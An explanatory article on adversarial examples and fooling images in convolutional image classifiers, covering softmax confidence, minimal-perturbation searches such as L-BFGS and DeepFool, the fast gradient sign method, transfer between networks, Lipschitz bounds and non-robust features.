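# Adversarial perturbations and fooling images in convolutional networks

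## How an image classifier assigns labels and confidence

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "lion" or "baseball", and a number expressing how strongly it favours that label. Through the 2010s the standard classifier was the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. These networks label ordinary photographs well but fail on two kinds of picture that no camera would normally produce. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, found by optimisation, that makes a classifier change its label while people see the same thing. The altered image is called an adversarial example. A fooling image is one that people do not recognise as any object but that a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and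 colleagues, 2013) reported adversarial examples, and *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported fooling images.

### From pixels to scores

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as frog, truck and airplane. ImageNet usually means the photographs for the 2012 edition of an annual recognition contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014): 1,281,167 for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test, in 1,000 classes. (The name also belongs to the database of some 14 million images behind the contest.)

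To a computer, each of these images is a list of numbers. An MNIST digit is 784 brightness values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Colour images need three values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, is a list of 150,528. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, 784 numbers fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Every picture of MNIST's size is one point in that space, and pictures that differ only slightly lie close together. With 256 grey levels per pixel, there are about 10^1888 possible pictures of this size, and nearly all of them look like static.

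A convolutional network takes an image and returns one raw score per class. In a convolutional layer, a filter, which is a small grid of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with the right weights gives a large result wherever there is a vertical edge, for example. The network then sets negative results to zero, and pooling steps shrink the grid of results, often by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Later layers apply more filters to the output of earlier ones, so their results depend on increasingly large patches of the image. The network ends with one or more fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

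Three early networks come up repeatedly. LeNet was designed in the 1990s to read digits and has five layers of adjustable weights. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, follows the same plan with eight layers (Dive into Deep Learning, *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*). *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presents GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers but only a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet.

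Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, call the list of raw class scores the activation vector; other authors call its entries logits. For a network with ImageNet's classes, the vector has 1,000 entries. Each score can be any positive or negative number, and the network's label is the class with the highest score. The network computes these scores for every possible input image, including static.

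### From scores to confidence

A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into numbers that look like probabilities. If the network gives image *x* the scores *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the softmax confidence of class *j* is

$$P(j \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_j(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{v_i(x)}}$$

Exponentiating makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. Here is the calculation for an imaginary network with three classes:

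| Class | Score | Exponential of the score | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 20.086 | 0.844 |
| Dog | 1 | 2.718 | 0.114 |
| Car | 0 | 1.000 | 0.042 |

Because the exponential grows so fast, modest differences between scores become large differences in confidence. Doubling the three scores to 6, 2 and 0 raises the confidence for "cat" from 0.844 to 0.980. Subtracting 10 from each of the original scores shrinks every exponential by the same factor, so −7, −9 and −10 still give 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Softmax confidence therefore depends only on the differences between scores, and a picture that matches "cat" badly can still get 84% for it if it matches "dog" and "car" worse.

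The shares also have to sum to 1 whatever the input is. If the three-class network is shown a teapot, it will divide all its confidence among cat, dog and car, because it has no output for "none of these". ImageNet's longer list of classes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that only three of the 1,000 classes are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver), so a photograph of a nurse has no suitable label. Bendale and Boult show a picture of rocks that AlexNet labels "baseball".

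The softmax formula allows an even spread of confidence for an unfamiliar input, such as about a third for each of three classes, but does not ensure it. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, and its average confidence in the top-scoring digit was 91%. On real digits that it mislabelled, the average was 86%. They conclude that this number alone is a poor measure of how sure anyone should be of the label.

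High confidence is still some evidence of a correct label on familiar kinds of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues ran AlexNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and found a median confidence of 86.7% when the label was right and 33.7% when it was wrong (60.3% overall). The 86.7% figure is a useful baseline for judging other confidence scores.

### Training, testing and the input gradient

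The weights come from training. For each training image, the program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. In the table above, the loss is 0.17 if the picture really shows a cat and 3.17 if it shows a car.

The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes all these rates in a single pass from the last layer back to the first. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with another batch of images. Nguyen and colleagues needed 450,000 such steps of 256 images each, about ten days on one graphics processor, to train a version of AlexNet.

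The same backward pass can go one stage further. Hold the weights fixed, treat the pixel values as the adjustable quantities, and backpropagation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, or input gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, write it as

$$\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

where *J* is the loss, *θ* the weights, *x* the image and *y* its correct label. It has one entry per colour value. If the entry for some value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. A single entry rarely amounts to much, but the whole gradient shows which way to push all 150,528 values at once in order to make the network do worse. One can equally take the gradient of the confidence in a chosen class, "starfish" for instance, and follow it upward. Ordinary training only ever adjusts the weights. For anyone who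 wants to build a misleading image, the input gradient is the natural tool.

After training, researchers measure accuracy on images that they held back. Nguyen and colleagues' copy of LeNet mislabels 0.94% of held-out MNIST digits; their AlexNet gives the wrong top label to 42.6% of ImageNet's validation photographs, in a list of classes that includes more than a hundred breeds of dog. These figures hold for a particular supply of images. Russakovsky and colleagues explain how the ImageNet organisers built theirs: they sent class names to image search engines, paid people online to check whether each result showed the right object, collected the validation and test photographs by the same procedure as the training photographs, and split them at random. All three sets therefore come from very nearly the same natural-image distribution, meaning the range of photographs that the procedure turns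 up, with the frequencies at which they occur. (For MNIST the corresponding distribution consists of scanned digits.)

Test accuracy is an average over that distribution. It estimates how often the network will be right about another photograph gathered in the same way. It gives no information about images that would never be gathered that way, even those very close to a test photograph. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this as a possible explanation for how good test results could coexist with the failures they had found. Adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie near virtually every image in it. They admitted that they did not know how often such images occur. Goodfellow and colleagues were harsher, comparing the classifier to a "Potemkin village" that is convincing on naturally occurring data but hollow elsewhere.

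### Measuring a change to an image

Researchers commonly use one of two measures to define a "small change". Both treat the perturbation as a list *r* with one entry for each colour value. The L2 size of *r* is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Its L-infinity size is its largest entry, ignoring sign.

For an image of four grey pixels, the perturbation (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) has an L2 size of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an L-infinity size of 0.04. Adding 0.025 to all four pixels instead gives the same L2 size but an L-infinity size of 0.025. A limit on the L2 size allows a few pixels to change a lot if the rest stay the same, whereas a limit on the L-infinity size caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels changed.

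In a large image, the L-infinity and L2 sizes of a change can differ greatly. Digital pictures commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest step is 1/255 of the range, about 0.004. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by that step gives an L-infinity size of 0.004 and an L2 size of about 1.5. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 gives a smaller L2 size, exactly 1, but the largest possible L-infinity size. Because L2 size grows with the number of pixels, Szegedy and colleagues report it divided by the square root of that number, which gives a typical change per pixel. This is 0.025 for both four-pixel examples.

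Both measures approximate, imperfectly, how noticeable a change is to people. For example, shifting a finely patterned photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change by either measure, though hardly anyone would notice.

### Two different failures

These definitions sharpen the difference between an adversarial example and a fooling image. An adversarial example begins as a photograph that the network labels correctly. After the change, people still give the right label, but the network does not. The wrong label counts as an error even if the network assigns it low confidence. The altered picture stays close to the original in image space, and the L2 or L-infinity distance between them is the natural measure of how bad the failure is, since a failure is worse when a smaller change is enough to cause it.

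A fooling image belongs to none of the classes the network can choose from. The network must still rank some class first, so the label by itself can hardly be a mistake, and the error lies in the confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues, who use the older name "rubbish class examples", treat these images as false positives and say the output should ideally be spread almost evenly over the classes. The threshold for too much confidence is a matter of convention. Goodfellow and colleagues count anything above 50% as an error, while Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that score above 99%. Fooling images have no original photograph from which to measure a distance, and they generally lie far from anything in the training set.

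Both definitions depend on human judgement. A person must judge that an adversarially perturbed picture still shows the same thing, and that a fooling image shows nothing recognisable. A clear photograph of an object outside the classifier's list of labels, like the rocks above, fits neither definition, but the classifier must still give it a listed label because it has no "none of these" output.

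Adversarial examples and fooling images may call for different search methods. Szegedy and colleagues note that random sampling around a photograph is an inefficient way to find an adversarial example, whereas plain noise already gets high confidence from some digit classifiers. Another question is why either kind of image exists in networks that do so well on held-out photographs, and whether both kinds have the same cause. Whether they matter outside the laboratory depends on what could put one in front of a working system. If they are as improbable as Szegedy and colleagues suggest, this would seldom happen by chance, but Nguyen and colleagues imagined someone holding up a sheet of white noise to a security camera in place of a face.

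## Finding the smallest change that alters a label

Before 2013, researchers generally expected that a change too small to see would not alter the label a good image classifier gave to a correctly labelled photograph, since the photograph would still show the same thing. Szegedy and colleagues tested this assumption by searching for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label of their choosing. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018), their results went against what many researchers were then coming to believe, which was that distances between a network's internal features matched how different two pictures look to people.

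### The search as an optimisation problem

Let *x* be an image with *m* colour values, *f* the classifier and *l* the chosen wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the perturbation *r* that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \quad \text{and} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first condition requires the network to give the altered image the label *l*. The second requires the result to be a valid picture, so a white pixel cannot become brighter. The solution *x* + *r* is the closest image to *x*, in L2 distance, that the network labels *l*.

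A linear classifier with two classes computes a score *w*·*x* + *b* and picks the class by its sign, so the smallest change that brings the score to zero can be calculated exactly. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives this change as −(*w*·*x* + *b*)*w*/‖*w*‖², ignoring the limits on pixel values. With weights (3, 4) and a score of 0.5, the change is (−0.06, −0.08), which has an L2 size of 0.1. A slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label.

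A deep network has no such formula, and the condition on the label gives an optimiser nothing to follow. Most tiny changes leave the label exactly as it was, so the label alone does not show which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced that condition with a loss that falls smoothly as the network's confidence in *l* rises, and minimised

$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

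The constant *c* sets the price of changing the image. If *c* is very high, the cheapest choice is to change nothing, and the image keeps its label. If *c* is close to zero, the optimiser makes the image far more ostrich-like to the network than the label requires, with a larger perturbation than necessary. The best value is the highest *c* at which the label still changes. (Szegedy and colleagues ask for the lowest *c*, which would be right if the constant multiplied the loss instead.)

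For each value of *c*, they minimised the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS. This is a standard optimisation method that follows the gradient, here the input gradient, and uses the last few gradients to estimate how the surface curves. "Box-constrained" means it keeps every colour value between 0 and 1.

*Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015) gives the full procedure as an algorithm, with the constant multiplying the loss. The algorithm starts with a tiny constant and doubles it until the optimiser returns an image with the target label. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a constant that fails and one that works, each time keeping the half that contains the switch from failure to success, until the interval is negligible. Each run starts from an earlier run's perturbation to save time. For OverFeat, an ImageNet network, every run adjusts 146,523 colour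 values.

Researchers had already used optimisation to get past other kinds of classifier. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used gradient descent to hide malicious PDF files from support vector machines and small neural networks. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes even earlier attacks on linear spam filters. Biggio and colleagues limited how much a file could change and looked for the version within that limit that the classifier would score as most harmless. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label.

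### Why the answer is only approximate

The penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss has many valleys. The optimiser starts at the photograph, goes downhill and stops in one of them, even if a closer adversarial example lies in another direction.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close an attack comes to the smallest possible change. They trained a fully connected MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, small enough for a verification program to prove that no adversarial example lies within a given distance of a digit. They compared these proven minima with the results of a stronger version of the penalty method, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Where the program finished, the L-infinity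 sizes from the penalty method were within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Such proofs are infeasible for a network like AlexNet because the exact problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently as networks grow.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, improves on the original L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues. It repeatedly treats the network as linear around the current image and applies the formula above. On a LeNet trained on MNIST, its perturbations averaged 20% of the image's L2 norm, against 25% for L-BFGS. On a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, the averages were almost equal, at 2.3% for DeepFool and 2.4% for L-BFGS, but DeepFool took about one second per image and L-BFGS took more than fifty.

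All these errors can make a reported distortion larger than the true minimum but never smaller, because the minimum can't exceed any change that produces a wrong label. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial Frontiers* that current methods also return upper bounds, and that different solvers can give different answers for the same image.

### Results on photographs

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet with "ostrich" as the target label. Over 64 examples, the average distortion (L2 size divided by the square root of the number of values) was 0.006508, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. The altered photographs look the same as the originals, so the published figure shows the differences multiplied by ten. The images shown were chosen at random.

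"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that the search succeeded for every image tested on every network studied. One network had about a billion weights and was trained on unlabeled YouTube images. The researchers trained a car detector on its output, and small changes to pictures of cars made the detector miss them.

The ostrich experiment used 64 photographs and one target class. Robinson and Graham (2015) repeated it on a much larger scale with GoogLeNet in *Confusing Deep Convolution Networks by Relabelling*. Their search was simpler than L-BFGS and moved every colour value by equal steps, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. They took ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tried to give them each of the other 999 labels, with the distortion capped at 0.01. This worked for 98.7% of the pairs of classes, and no pair was markedly harder than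 the rest, so the earlier result did not depend on choosing ostrich as the target.

### Results on handwritten digits

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on MNIST and measured the average distortion needed to reduce each one's accuracy on the training digits to 0%. Three were linear classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reproducing its input.

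| Classifier | Test error on unaltered digits | Average distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of about 0.06, or roughly 15 grey levels out of 255, was enough for three of the six networks, including both with hidden layers. This is about nine times the AlexNet figure. The changes are visible as faint smudges, but the digits remain easy to read.

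Random noise of similar size does almost nothing, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training digits in either network with hidden layers. Szegedy and colleagues also show digits with noise of standard deviation 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white. People can hardly read these digits, but accuracy was still 51%.

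Higher accuracy did not make classifiers harder to fool. The best network had less than a quarter of the test error of the weakly regularised linear classifier, but almost the same distortion was enough to change its labels. Strong weight decay raised the distortion needed to fool the linear classifier to 0.14, but the classifier then mislabelled a fifth of ordinary digits.

None of these six classifiers is convolutional. Szegedy and colleagues said that they had no MNIST results for convolutional networks, and that only their first qualitative experiments with AlexNet suggested similar behaviour. Tabacof and Valle later ran the search on 125 test digits with a convolutional network that had a test error of 0.8%. The changes had a standard deviation of about 23 grey levels, or 0.09, which is somewhat larger than for the fully connected networks but of the same order of magnitude.

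### Transfer to other networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the smallest perturbation depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights. If it did, an image made to fool one network would not fool another. They fed each classifier the digits they had altered to fool the other five.

The error rates vary widely. The network with 100-unit layers mislabelled 20.3% of the images made for the one with 200-unit layers, while the 200-unit network mislabelled 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit one. Both had labelled every unaltered training digit correctly. Other error rates are weaker evidence that the changes to the images caused the mistakes. The linear classifier with strong weight decay mislabelled 21.1% of the images made for the 100-unit network, but it had also mislabelled 21.2% of the unaltered training digits.

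In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues removed the shared training data by splitting the 60,000 training digits into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C each have two hidden layers of 100 units, while B has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They then altered test digits for each network, and also stretched each perturbation to a distortion of 0.1 without changing its direction.

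| Test digits | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0 | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for A, amplified | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for B, amplified | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Made for C, amplified | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
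| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Transfer between the two halves is weak at the original size, where images made for A raise C's error from 2.1% to 5.9%. After amplification, C's error is 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. This is probably because the search stops as soon as it crosses A's boundary between two labels. C's boundary lies in roughly the same direction but not at exactly the same distance, so a perturbation that barely crosses A's boundary often doesn't reach C's.

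Later evidence from convolutional networks fits this pattern. Robinson and Graham found that their barely altered photographs did not transfer between GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allowed much larger changes, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale for each colour value. They made images on one convolutional network, ResNet-50, by taking ten steps along the sign of the gradient. These images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time, two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, 36.5% and 17.7% of the time, and a vision transformer, which has a different design, 7.5% of the time. GRA, a newer method designed specifically for transfer, raised the last three figures to 84.6%, 81.9% and 46.3%. Altered images can therefore transfer between convolutional networks, but how often they do depends heavily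 on the size of the change and the method used to make it.

### Bounding a network's sensitivity layer by layer

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much a small change could grow on its way through AlexNet. The Lipschitz constant of a layer is the smallest number *L* for which

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x+r)\| \le L\,\|r\|$$

holds for every input *x* and every change *r*, where *φ* is the layer's output. A constant of 2 means that no change can more than double in L2 size as it passes through.

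A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed number to each result and sets negative results to zero. Adding fixed numbers does not change the difference between two outputs, and setting negative values to zero cannot increase it. So the layer's constant is at most the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Max pooling cannot increase a difference either. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so multiplying the layers' bounds gives a bound for the whole network.

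Szegedy and colleagues give bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. The product of these bounds is about 790,000, excluding the normalisation layers, which have their own factors.

Such a bound can guarantee that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance. Suppose the top class leads the next by 10 points. Closing that gap means moving the list of scores by an L2 distance of at least 10/√2, or about 7.1. With a bound of 790,000, the perturbation must then have an L2 size of at least 0.000009. But changing one colour value by a single 8-bit step is already a perturbation of size 0.004, so the guarantee is useless for real images. A small bound would be useful, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising large bounds during training.

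As they stress, a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist. For example, a first layer might double one number and halve another, and a second layer might halve the first and double the second. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound, which is their product, is 4. But together the layers return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product overestimates the true constant unless the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

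In practice these directions seldom line up. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, but they could estimate it well for small networks with only two inputs. For one such network with ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the estimated true constant was about 17. Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. The product was about 2,510, but the greatest stretching they measured in the immediate neighbourhood of any of 500 ImageNet photographs was 1.44.

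Even modest stretching can change a label. Zou and colleagues moved photographs in the direction to which these layers were most sensitive, and AlexNet's label changed after a shift of roughly 1% of the photograph's L2 norm. Whether the label changes depends on how far the scores move compared with the top class's lead. The layer bounds contain no information about that lead, so the evidence that adversarial examples exist comes from the altered images.

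### Rare but dense pockets

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare, yet close to almost every test image. They pictured adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" and compared them to the rational numbers. Every point on the number line has fractions as close to it as you like, yet a point chosen at random is almost certainly not a fraction.

The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be exact. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" scores higher than every other label for one image, it also does so for every image close enough to it. Each pocket therefore has some volume, whereas the rational numbers have zero total length.

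Measurements suggest that the adversarial pockets are fairly large. When Szegedy and colleagues amplified their perturbations by more than half, the targeted network still misclassified every image, so the larger perturbations had not pushed the images out of the pockets. Tabacof and Valle added random noise to 125 adversarial examples for each of their networks, with 100 samples at every noise level. They needed noise considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbations to leave the pockets completely, especially on ImageNet. The regions around the original images were even more stable.

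Transfer is also hard to explain if the pockets arise from the quirks of each training run, because a network trained on entirely different digits should not then share them. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their layer bounds do not explain transfer. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a different cause: networks behave too much like linear classifiers.

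## Why a tiny change can alter the label

Goodfellow and colleagues began with the simplest case, a linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values. Szegedy and colleagues had already fooled linear classifiers on MNIST with changes about the same size as those that fooled deep networks, so the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, one earlier explanation, could not fully explain the effect. Another earlier explanation was overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training images.

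### How small changes add up

Adding a perturbation *η* to an image changes a linear classifier's score, *w*·*x* + *b*, by *w*·*η*:

$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta$$

Suppose no colour value may change by more than *ε*. To raise the score as far as possible, add *ε* wherever the weight is positive and subtract *ε* wherever it is negative, so that *η* = *ε* sign(*w*). Every value then pushes the score upwards, by *ε* times the size of its weight. With *n* values and an average weight size of *m*, the total shift is

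$$w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

For a 224-by-224 colour image, *n* is 150,528. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of one 8-bit step, 1/255, the score moves by 0.01 × 150,528 / 255, or about 5.9. If two classes each had a probability of 50%, raising one class's score by 5.9 would increase its probability to 99.7%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect on the score, because their contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have size *m* = 0.01 and each of the *n* input values goes up or down by *ε* = 1/255 at random, the score typically shifts by *εm*√*n*, or about 0.015. A change aligned with the signs of the weights shifts it 388 times as much, although it has the same L2 and L-infinity sizes. For a 784-pixel MNIST digit, the ratio would be only 28.

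A classifier reacts to whatever in the image lines up with its weights, even if something else is far more conspicuous. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages inside pictures. They demonstrated it on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%, and the pattern they added looked nothing like a 3 or a 7.

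The formula assumes that weights stay roughly constant in size as images get larger. If *m* shrank in proportion to 1/*n*, the shift would not grow. High dimension therefore makes large shifts possible, but their size depends on what a given classifier has learned.

### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights connecting pixels to scores. Over a short enough distance, though, its loss *J* is approximately linear:

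$$J(\theta, x + \eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$$

The input gradient now plays the part of *w*, and the same reasoning gives the most damaging change under an L-infinity limit:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It takes one backward pass, whereas the L-BFGS search runs an optimiser many times for each image. Unlike that search, it fixes the size of the change in advance and aims to increase the network's loss as much as possible within that limit.

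Goodfellow and colleagues expected this to work because designers deliberately make networks nearly linear so that they are easier to train. A rectified linear unit sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A maxout unit, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, is piecewise linear. Even networks with S-shaped response curves train best when most units stay in the nearly straight middle part of the curve.

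| Classifier | *ε* | Error on altered images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier, MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network, MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An *ε* of 0.25 is a visible change, a quarter of the range from black to white. People still read such digits easily, because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images whose values have a standard deviation of about 0.5. On an ImageNet photograph, a change of about one 8-bit step altered GoogLeNet's label.

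The method's success suggests that the networks are close to linear over a distance of *ε*. If the loss curved sharply near each image, a single gradient would not reliably predict the loss that far away. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested two other explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging many networks should remove them. However, a combination of twelve maxout networks still mislabelled 91.1% of images made to fool the whole group. The second was that networks are vulnerable because they don't learn what digits look like. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, which is trained to learn this, mislabelled 97.5% of adversarial images.

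Radial basis function (RBF) networks, which are much less linear, behaved differently. Their units respond strongly only to inputs near a learned template. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. However, it was a weak classifier, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, every model nonlinear enough to resist the changes also had high error on its training images. They suspected a trade-off between how easy a network is to train and how hard it is to fool.

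### Broad regions and transfer

In the linear account, adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than the scattered pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described. To change the label, a perturbation only has to point partly along the loss gradient and be large enough. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily along its gradient-sign direction and recorded a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of step sizes *ε*.

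Broad regions help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the gradients of two networks point in roughly similar directions, a change that raises the loss of one will usually raise the loss of the other. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that their perturbations transferred much better when amplified. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the data, so networks trained on separate halves would have the same weaknesses.

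In one test, a linear softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network classified adversarial examples made for a deep maxout network. On images that both it and the maxout network got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for the RBF network was 54.3%. Without that restriction, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%, but those depend heavily on how often each classifier errs.

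The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the proposal, but 54.3% is still far above the 11% expected from random choices among nine wrong digits. Some agreement could arise because almost any classifier is more likely to mistake a badly drawn 4 for a 9 than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest instead that the RBF network is partly linear too, since it matched the softmax classifier's wrong answers 53.6% of the time. They accept that linearity does not explain all the shared mistakes. The comparison covers only one dataset and three models.

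### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The linear account does not explain why a trained network is sensitive to one direction and not another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that many of these directions carry real information about the label. Training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint texture as readily as a pair of ears if both predict "cat".

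They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y f*(*x*) is positive on average over the natural-image distribution. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \, f(x + \delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

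Here Δ is the set of allowed changes. A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It helps on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong class.

To find out whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that all seemed to have the wrong label. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they chose a wrong class, made an adversarial example for that class and gave the altered image that label. They used projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever the total change exceeds a limit, in this case an L2 size of 0.5, or about 2.3 grey levels per colour value. In one version, the wrong class was always the next on the list, so every picture of a cat was altered slightly and labelled "deer".

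A new network trained on these pictures correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. If it had learned from what people see in the pictures, it would have called real cats deer and scored close to zero. The altered pixels must have contained something that also occurs in real photographs of deer. Accuracy was 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, and 95.3% for a network trained normally.

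The result with random labels is weaker evidence. A small push towards "deer" may faintly add features that people could recognise, and a network can learn from them when the visible content is otherwise unrelated to the label. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. In the cat-to-deer version, visible features consistently favour the wrong answer, so this effect can't explain the 43.7% accuracy.

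Shared features would also explain transfer, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on wrongly labelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

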